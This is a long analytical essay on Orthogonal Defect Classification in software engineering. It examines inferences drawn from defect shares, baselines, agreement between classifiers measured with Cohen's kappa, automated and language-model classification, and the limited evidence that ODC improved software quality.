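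This is stronger evidence for the method than the hindsight pilot. The researchers noticed a gap in the counts, formed a hypothesis about the reviewers and checked it against information outside the counts, early enough for the organisation to act. However, they do not report how many interface defects the second review found. If it found none, the designers may have done their work well even though the first review was weak.

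The case also shows why an analyst might combine attributes. The totals for interface defects and for lateral compatibility might each have looked normal, but the number of defects in both categories was zero, which was suspicious. An analyst can look for such gaps with data from a single stage.

### Why did testing take so long?

In *Test and Development Process Retrospective*, Chillarege and Prasad (2002), both at Chillarege's own company, used triggers to analyze about 1,000 defects found over 200 days in a web application for businesses. The application was in its fourth or fifth version, and testing still seemed slow even though the developers had put more effort than before into requirements and design. Testers found defects slowly for the first 40 days, faster until day 100, and then slowly again.

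The testers gave each defect a priority. Priority 1 meant they could not continue testing until the developers supplied a fix. In the first 40 days, 70% of the defects had this priority. That share fell by about 20 percentage points in the second stage, as the testers began to find defects faster.

More than half of the defects had the trigger "coverage", which means that testers found them with the simplest kind of test, using a single function in an ordinary way. Chillarege and Prasad argued that developers could have found such defects earlier by inspecting the code or running unit tests. These defects can also block other tests. If an application can't create an order, nobody can test changing the order, cancelling it or paying for it. The 1991 study proposed a similar mechanism for initialization defects, and such blocking is consistent with the S-shaped curve.

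As testing continued, the share of coverage triggers fell and the share of "variation" triggers rose. In a variation test, the tester tries the same function with many different values. Chillarege and Prasad considered this change the best evidence that the product was becoming stable. They warned that workload and stress triggers were absent, so customers might later encounter faults that appear under those conditions. Because the mix of triggers was similar in every component, they attributed the problem to how the whole organisation worked. They did not test this similarity statistically because more than 20% of the table's cells contained fewer than five defects.

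Chillarege and Prasad concluded that the testers were not solely responsible for the delay and that better inspection and unit testing might halve the testing time. The recommendation is reasonable, given how simple most of the tests were. But they also wrote that the large share of coverage triggers by itself explained the delays. Formal testing had begun when as few as half of the modules may have been ready, so the testers may also have been waiting for code. A record of how many days the testers spent waiting for fixes, and how many for new modules, would help decide between the two explanations.

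Another of their inferences is less convincing. They attributed the small number of defects with the trigger "design conformance" to the improved design work. But they define this as a review trigger, used when someone compares a design with a document or guideline. A tester running the program would seldom record it, however poor the design was. The number of function defects would have been better evidence, but they relied on triggers and did not analyse defect types.

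### A share can change when its defects do not

Most of these inferences use shares, and the share of one defect type also depends on the counts of the other types. Suppose testers find 80 defects in March and 30 in April, and 20 are function defects in each month. The share of function defects rises from 25% to 67%, although their number has not changed. The other defects have fallen from 60 to 10, perhaps because the programmers have started to inspect one another's code. An analyst who looked only at the shares might conclude that the design had deteriorated.

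A category's share can also stay the same when its count rises. In the inference tree, 6 function defects out of 120 counted as low. If a badly managed code library had produced hundreds of build defects in the same period, the testers might have found 30 function defects out of 600. The share would still be 5%, and an analyst following the tree would blame the function testers, even though they had found five times as many function defects.

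Chillarege and Bassin found that the number of faults with system test triggers stayed fairly flat over the two years, while the number with review and inspection triggers peaked at about a year and then fell rapidly. The share of system test triggers therefore rose, although customers were not finding many more faults that way.

The simplest remedy is to report the number of defects beside each category's share. This allows a rough check of the 1992 pilot. Almost half of its roughly 800 defects came from the last period, and about half of those, or nearly 200, were function defects. The three earlier periods together had a little over 400 defects, and the share of function defects was never much above 30%, so at most about 130 were function defects. These are estimates from samples, but the number of function defects seems to have risen along with their share, so the objection does not overturn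 the pilot's main finding.

Defect counts can also mislead because more testing usually finds more defects. Twenty function defects in 100 hours of testing is four times the rate of 20 in 400 hours. An analyst can divide the count by the hours of testing or by the size of the product. Chillarege and Prasad divided by size and reported about one defect per function point, a measure of how much a program does for its users. They gave the industry average as about half that.

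A third remedy is to plot a separate growth curve for each defect type. Ray, Bhandari and Chillarege modified the S-shaped model to build such typed growth models. Suppose an analyst fits one curve to function defects and another to assignment defects. If the function curve levels off near 60 and testers have found 54 function defects, about six remain, and this estimate does not change when programmers make fewer assignment mistakes. Chillarege and colleagues reported that initial experiments with typed models produced some better fits for long-term prediction.

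However, each type's curve is based on fewer defects than the pooled curve. If 800 defects were divided equally among eight types, each curve would have only 100. Typed models also share a weakness of growth models in general. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, consider growth models of limited use at best for predicting the reliability of software in development. One reason is that corrections sometimes introduce new defects, so reliability does not improve steadily.

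### High or low compared with what?

In the worked example, 40% was high at the design inspection and 5% was low at function test. Chillarege and colleagues give no fixed thresholds. They say people determine the criteria through experience, and different experience can completely change the diagnosis.

The same counts can lead to different conclusions at companies with different norms. If function defects normally make up 60% of the defects that a company's design inspectors find, then 40% is low and the path becomes low-low-high. The inspection probably let function defects through as well, and the manager should improve both stages. If function defects normally make up only 3% of the defects that another company's function testers find, then 5% is high and the path becomes high-high-high. The function testers may have done their job on a design so poor that many defects were left for system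 test.

Chillarege and colleagues recommend looking at trends until an organisation has calibrated the scheme. The analyst checks whether each category's share of defects is moving in the expected direction, which requires no threshold. This is useful when the change is as large as it was in the 1992 pilot. But function defects should peak twice, so a rise in their share is sometimes healthy. A team that designs, builds and tests a few new features every fortnight also has little reason to expect a steady fall over the whole project. The analyst would have to compare stages within each fortnight, where the defect counts may be very small.

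A better remedy is a baseline from the organisation's own past projects, and Tian lists historical baselines among the tools for analysing classified defects. If function defects made up 18% to 35% of the defects found in function test in ten earlier projects, a share of 5% is clearly unusual. A share of 16% would justify a few questions but not a new test plan. Building such a baseline is slow. Chillarege and Bassin wrote that it takes several years of systematic data collection and pilots just to establish the right values for an attribute, and they could draw on about 50 projects across IBM, more than a small company may ever complete.

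A team without a baseline could start with other people's data, although companies seldom publish their baselines. Idaho National Laboratory used historical ODC data to give a distribution of defect types for each stage of development, as part of a method for predicting software failure. The data recorded the activity in which each defect was found, so the laboratory had to match activities to stages. It matched design review with the concept and requirements stages, and code inspection with design and implementation. Another analyst might match them differently and get a different baseline from the same defects.

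A company can then give the borrowed figure less weight as its own data accumulate. Suppose the borrowed share of function defects is 25%, and the company counts it as 10 function defects among 40. In its first project, the company finds 12 among 120. The combined estimate is (10 + 12) / (40 + 120), or about 14%. After several projects, the original 40 will hardly affect the estimate. The choice of 40 is a judgement about how similar the other organisations are, and the analyst should check whether a different choice would change the conclusion.

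Even a good baseline only describes what is normal. If a company's past designs were all poor, a large share of function defects in system test will look normal, and the tree will give no warning. The baseline also becomes less useful when managers change the process, because the old thresholds for high and low may no longer apply, even if programmers classify repairs as before. The manager then has to investigate the suspected weakness directly, as the researchers did when they examined the skills of the design reviewers.

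## Do different people put the same defect in the same category?

A baseline from past projects is useful only if people still classify defects the same way. If a company's programmers used to record an added input check as a checking defect and their successors record it as an algorithm defect, the distribution of defect types changes even though programmers are making the same mistakes. In 1992, Chillarege and colleagues expected classifications based on the repair to be accurate, but in 1998 El Emam and Wieczorek still knew of no systematic study that had tested whether different people would choose the same category (*The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*).

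### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure is the share of defects that two people classify alike. It flatters them, because two people who choose at random also agree some of the time, especially if both choose one category very often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement one would expect by chance. Suppose two programmers agree on 80% of defects and would have agreed on 50% by chance. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Chance left 50 percentage points for them to earn, and they earned 30.

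The analyst estimates P_e from how often each person uses each category. Derek Jones gives an example in Shape of Code's *Classification of code updates* (2026), using data from an older study. Two people sorted 215 changes to Linux into four kinds of maintenance and agreed on 192 of them, or 89%. One person called 98 changes corrective and the other called 87 corrective, so if they had chosen independently, both would have said "corrective" for (98/215) × (87/215), or about 18%, of the changes. Adding the corresponding products for the other three kinds brings chance agreement, P_e, to 45%, which gives a kappa of 0.805.

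El Emam and Wieczorek treat values below 0.4 as inadequate, above 0.6 as good and above 0.75 as excellent. These thresholds come from other disciplines, such as medicine, and nobody derived them from how much error a defect analysis can tolerate.

Kappa can also be very low when people agree on almost everything. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of their annotations, yet kappa was 0.067 because nearly all the annotations fell into one class. The experts had very few chances to show they could tell the two classes apart, so the low kappa doesn't mean they were careless.

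### Inspectors at a German company

El Emam and Wieczorek studied a company where up to five developers were writing a data-analysis program of about 30,000 lines. Two people inspected each piece of code, and one of them had written it. Each read the code alone and classified the defects using a checklist. They then met to decide which defects were real and to agree on a class for each.

Three inspectors worked in two pairs. The first pair logged 432 defects, of which both members found 99, and the second logged 173, of which both found 41. Only the defects that both members found had two independent classifications. Kappa was 0.66 for the first pair and 0.82 for the second.

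The researchers then simulated the missing classifications 1,000 times for each pair. For example, if an inspector had put half of the defects that the meeting logged as interface under checking, the simulation gave each interface defect that he or she had missed a 50% chance of being put there too. Kappa averaged 0.80 for the first pair and 0.76 for the second, and almost never fell as low as 0.6. This is reassuring if people would classify the defects they miss like the ones they find, but a defect that an inspector overlooked may also be hard for him or her to classify.

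Developers told El Emam and Wieczorek that they sometimes had trouble distinguishing "data" defects from "assignment" defects, and the researchers suggested either merging the two classes or defining them more clearly. Merging them raised the first pair's kappa from 0.66 to 0.73 and left the second pair's at 0.82. But merging classes never reduces the number of defects on which two people agree, so a higher kappa alone doesn't justify it. The decision should also depend on whether anyone at the company uses the distinction.

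The results are good, but they concern an adapted scheme that dropped the timing and algorithm types and added several others, including naming conventions and understandability. Its function class covered logic, loops and computation, much of which belongs under algorithm in ODC. The study therefore can't show whether people agree on the boundary between function and algorithm, which an analyst relies on to infer that a design is weak. The inspectors also classified defects before anyone had repaired them, by answering questions about the code, such as whether variables had proper starting values. Documentation was the largest class of logged defects for both pairs, and a missing comment is probably easier to recognise than a design flaw.

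### 112 students and 24 planted defects

Falessi and Cantone tested a version of the scheme much closer to IBM's. They gave 112 second-year students six hours of training and then up to three hours to classify 24 defects, half in C++ and half in Java. Each defect was in a piece of code under 20 lines long, with comments that showed the fix. The researchers discarded two students' answers as outliers.

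On average, 69% of students gave the most common answer for a defect. Agreement depended heavily on the training. The average was 54% when the lectures had included no example of that kind of defect, and 89% when they had included two or more. Everyone attended the same lectures, so these figures compare different defects, not trained and untrained students. If the defects without examples were also harder, the figures would overstate the effect of training. Still, the difference is large. For two of the defects without examples, only 41 of the 110 students gave the most common answer, while 109 did for one of the defects with examples.

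The researchers also found that two students classifying the same defect gave different answers 43% of the time. If they had chosen at random from the seven options, counting a blank, they would have differed 86% of the time. Corrected for chance on that basis, agreement was about 0.5 overall, about 0.3 for defects without examples, and about 0.8 for those with the most examples. These figures are roughly comparable with those from the other experiments, though they aren't quite Cohen's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often each person chose each category.

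Falessi and Cantone's figure of 97% for "orthogonality" measures how often students chose exactly one type, whether or not they chose the same one. It shows that the students seldom felt unsure. Single answers that differed from the most common one were about ten times as frequent as blank and double answers combined, so a company can't rely on its programmers to flag the defects they are likely to misclassify.

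The experiment has other limits. The researchers graded the students partly on their performance, and they admitted that some might have shared answers, although neighbours received the defects in different orders. A function defect should require a formal design change, which is hard to show in twenty lines of code. The most common answer is also not necessarily right, and the researchers hoped to get reference answers from IBM's experts later.

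Henningsson and Wohlin (2004) asked eight people to each sort 30 faults from a repository, using the researchers' own variation of ODC. All eight had at least a master's degree but little experience of classifying defects. With the material they received, they did not reach satisfactory agreement, and Henningsson and Wohlin concluded that the classification might be subjective.

### Why the results differ so much

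Jones found the lowest agreement. He reanalysed data in which five people had read defect reports from two open-source projects and assigned each report a value for impact, the ODC attribute that records how a defect affects customers. Using a version of kappa for more than two people, he obtained 95% confidence intervals of 0.26 to 0.29 for 962 reports from the Compendium project and 0.28 to 0.33 for 675 reports from Mozilla. The intervals are narrow, so more reports would not have changed the estimates much. The low agreement did not surprise Jones, because he assumed that the five were outsiders who had only the text of the reports, and some impacts require knowledge of the product.

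Some of the best figures on agreement between people come from two attempts to automate ODC, because the researchers needed reliable labels to train their programs. In *Automating orthogonal defect classification using machine learning algorithms* (Lopes, Agnelo and colleagues, 2020), one researcher practised on 300 reports and then classified 4,096 others from three database products. Another researcher reclassified the defect type for a random sample of about 380 and chose the same type 90% of the time, for a kappa of 0.88. In *AutoODC* (Huang, Ng and colleagues), two analysts with six and three years of ODC experience classified the impact of 403 defects and agreed on 90% before discussing their differences. If both analysts used each category about as often as it appears in the final labels, they would have agreed on about 53% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.79.

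| Study | Attribute | Who classified | What they saw | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Emam and Wieczorek | Type, adapted list | Developers on the project | The code, before the fix | 0.66 and 0.82 |
| Falessi and Cantone | Type | Students | Short code with its fix | About 0.5, by a rougher measure |
| Lopes and colleagues | Type | Researchers | Reports with comments on the fix | 0.88 |
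| Huang and colleagues | Impact | Experienced ODC analysts | Text of the report | About 0.79, estimated |
| Shape of Code | Impact | Five people, probably outsiders | Text of the report | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Training and experience seem to matter most. Both groups that classified impact worked from text, but the analysts did far better than the five outsiders. Part of that gap may come from the category lists, since the analysts' defects fell into only six categories and the outsiders used 13.

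Seeing the fix should help people agree on defect type, because defect type describes the correction. *SelfHeal* (2026), a study of bugs in software built around language models, reports a kappa of 0.983 for people who labelled bugs by the pattern of the fix. The annotators measured their agreement after every tenth of the main data set, so they had many chances to find and settle differences. The German inspectors showed that people can agree without knowing the fix, but one member of each pair had written the code.

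Agreement also depends on the attribute. In the study by Lopes and colleagues, one checker reached what they call almost perfect agreement with the original researcher on most attributes but only moderate agreement, between 0.41 and 0.60, on triggers. Much of the disagreement about triggers came from disagreement about another attribute, the activity that exposed the defect. The original researcher had attributed 229 of the sampled defects to code inspection, and the checker assigned 77 of them, about a third, to some form of testing. Each activity has its own list of triggers, so two people who choose different activities usually have to choose different triggers too. The problem may be smaller when people classify defects as they find them, because they know what they were doing at the time.

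*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) reports a related contrast in mistakes that language models made while repairing programs. The same two annotators had an initial kappa of 0.82 when labelling mistakes in the repair and 0.49 when labelling mistakes in understanding. This fits Chillarege's argument for classifying defects by what is visible in the correction rather than by an inferred cause.

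None of these studies varied training, information and attribute separately, so their results can't show how much each affects agreement. An experiment could separate them by giving the same real defects to trained and untrained people, showing the fix to half of each group, and asking everyone to choose both the type and the trigger.

### What a few misfiled defects do to an inference

Suppose system testers find 10 function defects and 50 algorithm defects, but programmers record one in five of the algorithm defects as function.

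| | Function | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classification | 10 | 50 |
| Recorded classification | 20 | 40 |

The count of function defects has doubled, from 17% to 33% of the total, so a manager might order a design review that the product doesn't need. Yet the programmers classified 50 of the 60 defects correctly, and kappa between the correct and recorded types is 0.57, just short of what El Emam and Wieczorek call good. The rarer a type is, the more its count depends on misclassified defects of more common types. In a healthy project, function defects should be rare late in testing, when an analyst most wants to know how many there are.

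Trends are a little more robust. Suppose a fifth of algorithm defects are misrecorded as function defects. If the true number of function defects falls from 40 to 10 while algorithm defects stay at 50, the recorded number of function defects falls from 50 to 20. That is a drop of 60% rather than 75%, but the direction is right. If function defects instead stay at 10 while algorithm defects rise from 50 to 150, recorded function defects rise from 20 to 40, although the design has not changed. Reporting counts beside shares helps when a share moves only because other types changed, but it doesn't help here because the count itself is wrong. A change of staff can also produce a false trend if the new programmers misclassify more defects than the old ones.

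The one-in-five rate is made up, and the evidence suggests that other confusions are more common. For defects that students most often classified as checking, 95% of their answers were either checking or algorithm. For those they most often classified as relationship, 90% were either relationship or interface. Students also often confused assignment, algorithm and interface with one another. Falessi and Cantone say that Henningsson and Wohlin had also found algorithm confused with both assignment and checking. Confusing assignment with algorithm could lead a manager to review the wrong stage, because assignment defects point to coding and algorithm defects point to low-level design.

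A single kappa for the whole list can hide such problems because it behaves like an average that gives common types more weight. Programmers might agree on hundreds of documentation defects and disagree on most of the function defects, and kappa would still be high. A company should check how often people assign each pair of types to the same defect, as El Emam and Wieczorek did when they noticed the confusion between data and assignment. They also warn that unreliable classification can make the results of a chi-square test quite misleading. Analysts often use this test to see whether defect type is related to something else, such as whether a module is new.

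If a company knows its error rates, it can correct the counts. In the example, the 40 recorded algorithm defects are 80% of the true number, so the true number is 50, and 10 of the 20 recorded function defects are actually algorithm defects. To estimate the rates, someone has to reclassify a sample. Reclassifying 100 defects takes less than seven hours at four minutes each, the upper end of the range Chillarege and colleagues gave. The company also has to know which answer is right when the two classifications conflict.

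### Programs that assign the categories

A program that reads defect reports would save this labour and apply the same rule every time. AutoODC, by Huang and colleagues, learns to assign the impact attribute from examples that analysts have classified. In its basic form, it treats a report as a set of words and learns which words count for and against each category. The analysts also marked the phrases that led to their choice. The researchers made copies of each report with one marked phrase deleted, and trained the program to be less confident about the copy than the original. They also added the marked phrases as extra evidence and grouped those that meant the same thing, such as "appear truncated" and "text cutoff".

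The basic program matched the analysts' final labels for 74.2% of reports, and the full version for 80.2%. The analysts had put 284 of the 403 defects under capability, so a program that always answered "capability" would have scored 70%. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) points out that kappa equals accuracy corrected for chance if one treats a human annotator's answers as the truth. By that measure, the full version of AutoODC has a kappa of about 0.58 if it used each category about as often as the analysts did, and lower if it overused capability. The two analysts' kappa with each other was about 0.79.

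Lopes and colleagues set the harder task of predicting several attributes from the reports alone, and tried six kinds of learning algorithm. To keep the algorithms from favouring the most common category, they removed reports at random until every category of an attribute had the same number. The accuracy expected by chance is then one divided by the number of categories.

| Attribute | Categories used | Best accuracy | Chance | Corrected for chance |
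|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 85.6% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Activity | 4 | 47.6% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Impact | 8 | 33.3% | 12.5% | 0.24 |
| Qualifier | 3 | 39.7% | 33.3% | 0.10 |

The best accuracy for defect type was 34.7%. The programs did well only on the target, which required distinguishing code from build scripts, and reports usually mention build scripts by name. The programs could barely distinguish missing code from incorrect or extraneous code.

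Lopes and colleagues say the programs did poorly on type and qualifier because these attributes depend on changes in the code, which the programs were not given. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers who labelled the defects worked from the same reports, including the developers' comments about the fix, and still reached a kappa of 0.88 on defect type. The reports evidently contained a good deal of information that the programs failed to use. Balancing the data had also left them few training examples, and Lopes and colleagues found that accuracy generally improved with more data.

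Lopes and colleagues describe two other programs that used the fix to classify defects. One compared the structure of the code before and after the fix and sorted 1,174 defects into four broad categories with 64% to 79% accuracy. The other combined reports with fixes and sorted 500 defects into three broad categories with 77.8% accuracy. These scores aren't comparable with those for the full list of types because there were fewer categories to choose from.

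Researchers have begun to test language models, which can use much more than word counts, on detailed categories of bug. *Exploring Fine Grained Bug Report Categorization with Large Language Models* analyses 221,184 labels for 1,024 reports, an average of 216 per report, from several models and several wordings of the request. Comparing these labels can show how much a label depends on the wording of the request, which is a new source of disagreement. If a company rewords its instructions or changes models halfway through a project, its distribution of defect types may shift for reasons unrelated to the product.

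Some recent work uses ODC types without asking anyone to classify individual defects. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares code written by people and by AI. It uses static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it, and assigns each of their rules an ODC type, so the same warning always gets the same type. But ODC classifies corrections, and a warning has no correction yet, so the type depends on the researchers' judgement of how someone would fix that kind of problem. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) has a language model write bugs of specified ODC types, and repeats the claim that any bug fits exactly one type. The students disagreed even when they could see the fix, which suggests that people would not always choose the type the model was told to produce.

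### Accuracy when the human labels disagree

A program with 80% accuracy gave the same answer as the person who labelled the test cases 80% of the time. If 10% of those labels are wrong, a program that classifies every defect correctly will score only 90%, and one that has learned the labeller's mistakes can score higher. This is a particular risk with the 4,096 reports that Lopes and colleagues used, because one researcher supplied the original labels and the checks covered only part of them.

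A person should agree more often with a good program than with another person. Suppose two programmers each judge whether defects are function defects, and each is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A program that is always right would agree with each of them 80% of the time.

When one category dominates, a program that puts every case in that category can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. The experts in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with an automatic pipeline 95.7% of the time, which the paper presents as evidence that the pipeline was about as good as an expert. But if each expert independently marked 96% of the cases "correct", they would agree with each other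 on about 92%, and a program that marked everything "correct" would agree with each of them on 96%. The pipeline may be much better than such a program, but these percentages can't show that.

Kappa rules out this explanation, because a program that always gives the same answer has a kappa of zero. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people labelled web documents by features such as subject and education level. Each person had a higher average kappa with two language models than with the other people. This is better evidence that the models' labels depended on what was in the documents. It doesn't prove that the labels were right, since people and models can misread the definitions in the same way.

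For ODC, it would help to keep each person's answer as well as the one they agree on after discussion. Researchers could then compare a program with each person and see how it classifies the defects on which people disagreed. Some disagreements are mistakes that one person will admit on seeing the fix again. Others come from the definitions. The 1992 definitions allow either "checking" or "algorithm" for the online shop's repair that combined a check with a handling fee, so whether a program that answers "algorithm" is marked right depends on who labelled the test case. A more accurate program would not resolve this, but a rule for mixed repairs could, if people who read it then gave the same answer.

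## Is there good evidence that the scheme improved software?

A company can classify its defects consistently without improving its software. For ODC to have improved software, people had to use it, change their work because of the defect counts, and end up with fewer or less harmful defects as a result. There is less evidence for each of these steps than for the one before it.

### Who used ODC

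Chillarege's *What is Orthogonal Defect Classification?* names IBM, Motorola, Cisco, Lucent, Telcordia, Caterpillar, Cognizant and Satyam among the organisations that have used the scheme. The list doesn't show how many teams used it or for how long. At Lucent, for instance, Leszak, Perry and Stoll (2002) used their own classification to look for the root causes of defects in a product of about 900,000 lines.

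More is recorded about IBM's storage division. Messmore's *Process Metamorphosis in IBM SSD-SSD* describes how the division extended ODC to 35 projects. The division added six fields to the defect-tracking tools that programmers already used. A team had to produce evidence of an ODC analysis before IBM could announce or release its product.

This is large-scale use, though some of it was reluctant. Messmore advised a colleague at another site to spend a weekend correcting the data of a project whose team had shown little interest. He also urged the colleague to make ODC part of the approval process, because otherwise products could "go out the door with or without ODC".

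Researchers have also used the scheme outside commercial software. *Application of Orthogonal Defect Classification for Software Reliability Analysis* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2022) applies it in work on modernising nuclear power plants. In 2005, Freimut and colleagues called ODC a quasi-standard in industry and research.

### Decisions that teams made with the data

The team on one of Messmore's projects recorded 288 defects between design review and system test. Most of those found in function test were simple assignment errors, and the analysts judged that a code review could have caught them. The team found only 59% of its defects before formal testing began. For the next release, it added review time to the schedule.

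Bhandari, Halliday and colleagues (1993), in *A case study of software process improvement during development*, describe another IBM project, which used classified defects to improve its process while the work was still going on. Butcher, Munro and Kratschmer (2002), in *Improving software testing via ODC*, add three more teams:

- A team with a mature product chose new tests aimed at the defects that customers reported. According to Chillarege's *Case Studies*, it also wanted to cut warranty costs.
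- A team developing middleware, which is software that connects other programs, identified the parts of its system test that needed strengthening.
- A very small team with an inadequate test strategy saw that meeting its schedule was risky, postponed the release and added test scenarios.

Messmore also reports the first release that his division postponed because of ODC data. Delays are expensive, so these two cases are good evidence that managers took the counts seriously. They are weaker evidence that ODC was necessary, because a plain count of defects that was still climbing might have led to the same decisions. Butcher and colleagues report that the small team's product became more stable, but extra weeks of testing usually have that effect, whatever prompted them.

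### An evaluation from outside IBM

Freimut and colleagues worked with the part of Bosch that made electronic controls for petrol engines, where about 900 people developed software. They did not invent ODC, but they designed the scheme they evaluated, so their study is only partly independent.

Their scheme kept ODC's question about what the developer had corrected and added the question of where the defect was injected, which Chillarege and colleagues had rejected. At Bosch this second question had only two answers, the function specification and the code, and developers already sent each defect to the people responsible for one or the other. The researchers had planned a separate answer for the earlier concept work, but dropped it when interviews showed that such defects were hard to identify. This fits the original objection fairly well. People can say where a defect came from if the choice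 is simple and the organisation already makes it, but they struggle when they have to reconstruct the defect's history.

The researchers first estimated how defects flowed through development, to persuade management to pay for the new data. They combined existing counts with developers' opinions about where the defects had originated. The estimates suggested that reviewers and testers found most defects before system test and that code reviews worked well. The developers confirmed both points, but their agreement is weak evidence for the estimates, which were partly based on developers' opinions.

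The later results are based on classified defects. Two people classified 68 specification defects and agreed with a kappa of 0.65. Three types stood out among the specification defects found only after code review. Bosch's process experts agreed that earlier checks should have caught these types, and the company changed how it reviewed function specifications.

The count led clearly to a decision, with a check by people who knew the process. But a defect type can be common among escaped defects just because it is common overall. Suppose reviewers find 300 logic defects and miss 30, and find 20 initialization defects and miss 20. More logic defects escaped, yet the reviewers caught 91% of the logic defects and only half of the initialization defects. A manager who wants to train reviewers needs counts of both found and missed defects.

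Freimut and colleagues also tested whether the type distribution stayed stable when the process did not change, by dividing the function reviews into two equal groups and comparing them. The shares differed by at most three points for nine types and by eight points for one. They considered this rather stable, but that conclusion depends on the number of defects in each group, which they do not report. If each group had 100 defects and a type's true share was 15%, chance would typically produce a difference of about five points, so eight would be unremarkable. With 1,000 defects in each group, the typical difference from chance would be only 1.6 points, and a difference of eight would mean that the groups really differed.

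The pilot was still running when Freimut and colleagues wrote their paper. They hoped to use the distribution as a baseline for judging later changes, but they had not measured whether the new review let fewer defects through.

### Spacecraft anomalies

Lutz and Mikulski's *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* describes a pilot study at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that applied ODC to nearly 200 anomalies on seven spacecraft, which nobody can bring back for repair. An anomaly report can describe any behaviour that testers or operators did not expect, so it need not involve a defect in the code. Sometimes the operators had misunderstood software that worked as designed, and sometimes the anomaly revealed a requirement that nobody had recognised.

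If operators keep misreading correct behaviour, engineers can act on that finding by rewriting the procedure before the next mission. But the finding concerns requirements and operations, and Lutz and Mikulski had to adapt the scheme to reach it. Their "function/algorithm" defect type merges two types that IBM's analysts had to keep separate to judge whether a design was weak.

There are also too few anomalies to show the kind of trend that IBM followed. Two hundred anomalies across seven spacecraft average fewer than 30 per spacecraft, or three or four for each of the eight types.

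Lutz and Mikulski also applied an adapted scheme to anomalies found before launch, when engineers can still change the spacecraft. In *Adapting ODC for Empirical Evaluation of Pre-Launch Anomalies*, they state two aims, to describe these anomalies and to help NASA's projects adopt ODC. Whether projects that adopted it had fewer anomalies in flight is a separate question that would take many missions to answer.

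### Did quality rise?

Messmore makes the boldest claim, suggesting that ODC may be the first process method that can project improvement "with certainty", because a team can set a numerical goal for one kind of defect and say how it will reach it. One team planned to review error-recovery paths separately to halve the number of checking defects found in test. Another goal was to cut uninitialized variables by 15% with a tool that looks for them. These are targets from quality plans, and Messmore does not report whether the teams met them.

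Goals like these can also distort the data, because the people who fix defects choose the types. A team that has promised to halve its checking defects can partly meet that goal by recording borderline repairs as algorithm defects. A manager would notice this only by also tracking the total number of defects.

Messmore's account comes closest to showing a quality improvement in its description of a project that received ODC feedback after low-level design, unit test and function test. The team realised that its design had problems, especially in error recovery, and tested the code for longer before handing it over. Formal testers then found very few defects. However, the team had also removed a planned item from that release after it ran into trouble early, which would also have reduced the number of defects left to find. Messmore gives no field data for the finished product.

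Messmore also defends his division's projections in a way that makes them hard to refute. Suppose analysts project 50 defects in code review and 20 in function test, and the team finds 30 and 40. If 20 of the function-test defects are simple assignment errors, the analysts can count them under code review, where they should have been found, and the adjusted counts then match the projection exactly. His analysts remapped defects this way for two projects and concluded that the projections had been better than they looked. The remapping may help in deciding what reviewers should look for, but it doesn't change the fact that the projection failed to forecast what people would find, which was its purpose.

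Even a real fall in field defects might not be due to ODC. Managers often try a new method after an unusually bad release. If a product averages 60 field defects per release and the last one had 100, the next will probably be closer to 60 with or without ODC. Other improvements may also be under way, as at Bosch, which had been changing its development process for years under a general improvement programme.

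A comparison group deals with both problems. If field defects fall from 100 to 60 in projects that use ODC, and from 100 to 70 in similar projects that don't, the estimated effect of ODC is 10 defects, not 40. To test whether the categories themselves matter, the comparison projects should also get an analyst and the same number of feedback meetings, but discuss plain defect counts. Otherwise the benefit might come from the extra attention. Neither Messmore nor Freimut and colleagues had a comparison group, and such groups are rare in the ODC literature. Huber's records in *A Comparison of IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification to Hewlett Packard's Defect Origins* (1999) could not easily provide one either. He had helped seven development teams use Hewlett-Packard's scheme and one organisation analyse its ODC data, but that organisation could differ from the seven teams in many ways besides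 its categories.

### How hard would an experiment have been?

People who defend ODC can fairly reply that development methods are difficult to test. Companies don't build the same product twice, and projects vary a great deal. A standard formula gives a rough idea of the difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/δ)²

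projects in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the quality measure between projects and δ is the size of the effect. Suppose the standard deviation is half the mean. To detect a 20% reduction in field defects, σ/δ is 2.5 and each group needs 98 projects. That is far more than the roughly 50 projects on which Chillarege and Bassin could draw across the whole of IBM.

But detecting a halving of field defects would take only about 16 projects per group, because σ/δ is then 1. Messmore's division had 35 projects. It could have randomly chosen which would start using ODC in the first year and which in the second, so no project would have gone without the scheme for long. The reply therefore justifies the lack of evidence for a modest effect, which may well be the realistic kind, but not the lack of evidence for a dramatic one.

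### Results and norms that companies kept private

Most of the favourable reports come from people with a stake in the scheme. Chillarege invented it, set up the organisation that introduced it across IBM, and has consulted on it since 2001. Messmore had spent years promoting a succession of quality programmes at IBM, including quality circles and the Defect Prevention Process, and writes that his job was to convince programmers that each one was the answer.

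People with a stake in a method can still report on it accurately, and those who use it every day know things about it that an outsider would miss. Selective publication is a greater worry, because a company that tried ODC and saw no benefit had little reason to write a paper about it. Chillarege mentions that his training courses use several unpublished case studies, one of them numbered 29. Without the unpublished cases, outsiders can't tell whether the published ones are typical.

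Norms are just as scarce. Bosch treated its defect data as confidential, so Freimut and colleagues removed the defect type names from their charts. Messmore gives a distribution for system test in which function defects make up 27.9%, but he doesn't make clear whether this was normal for the division or came from one project. He also says that "missing" defects should generally be less than 30% of each type, but cites no data for that threshold.

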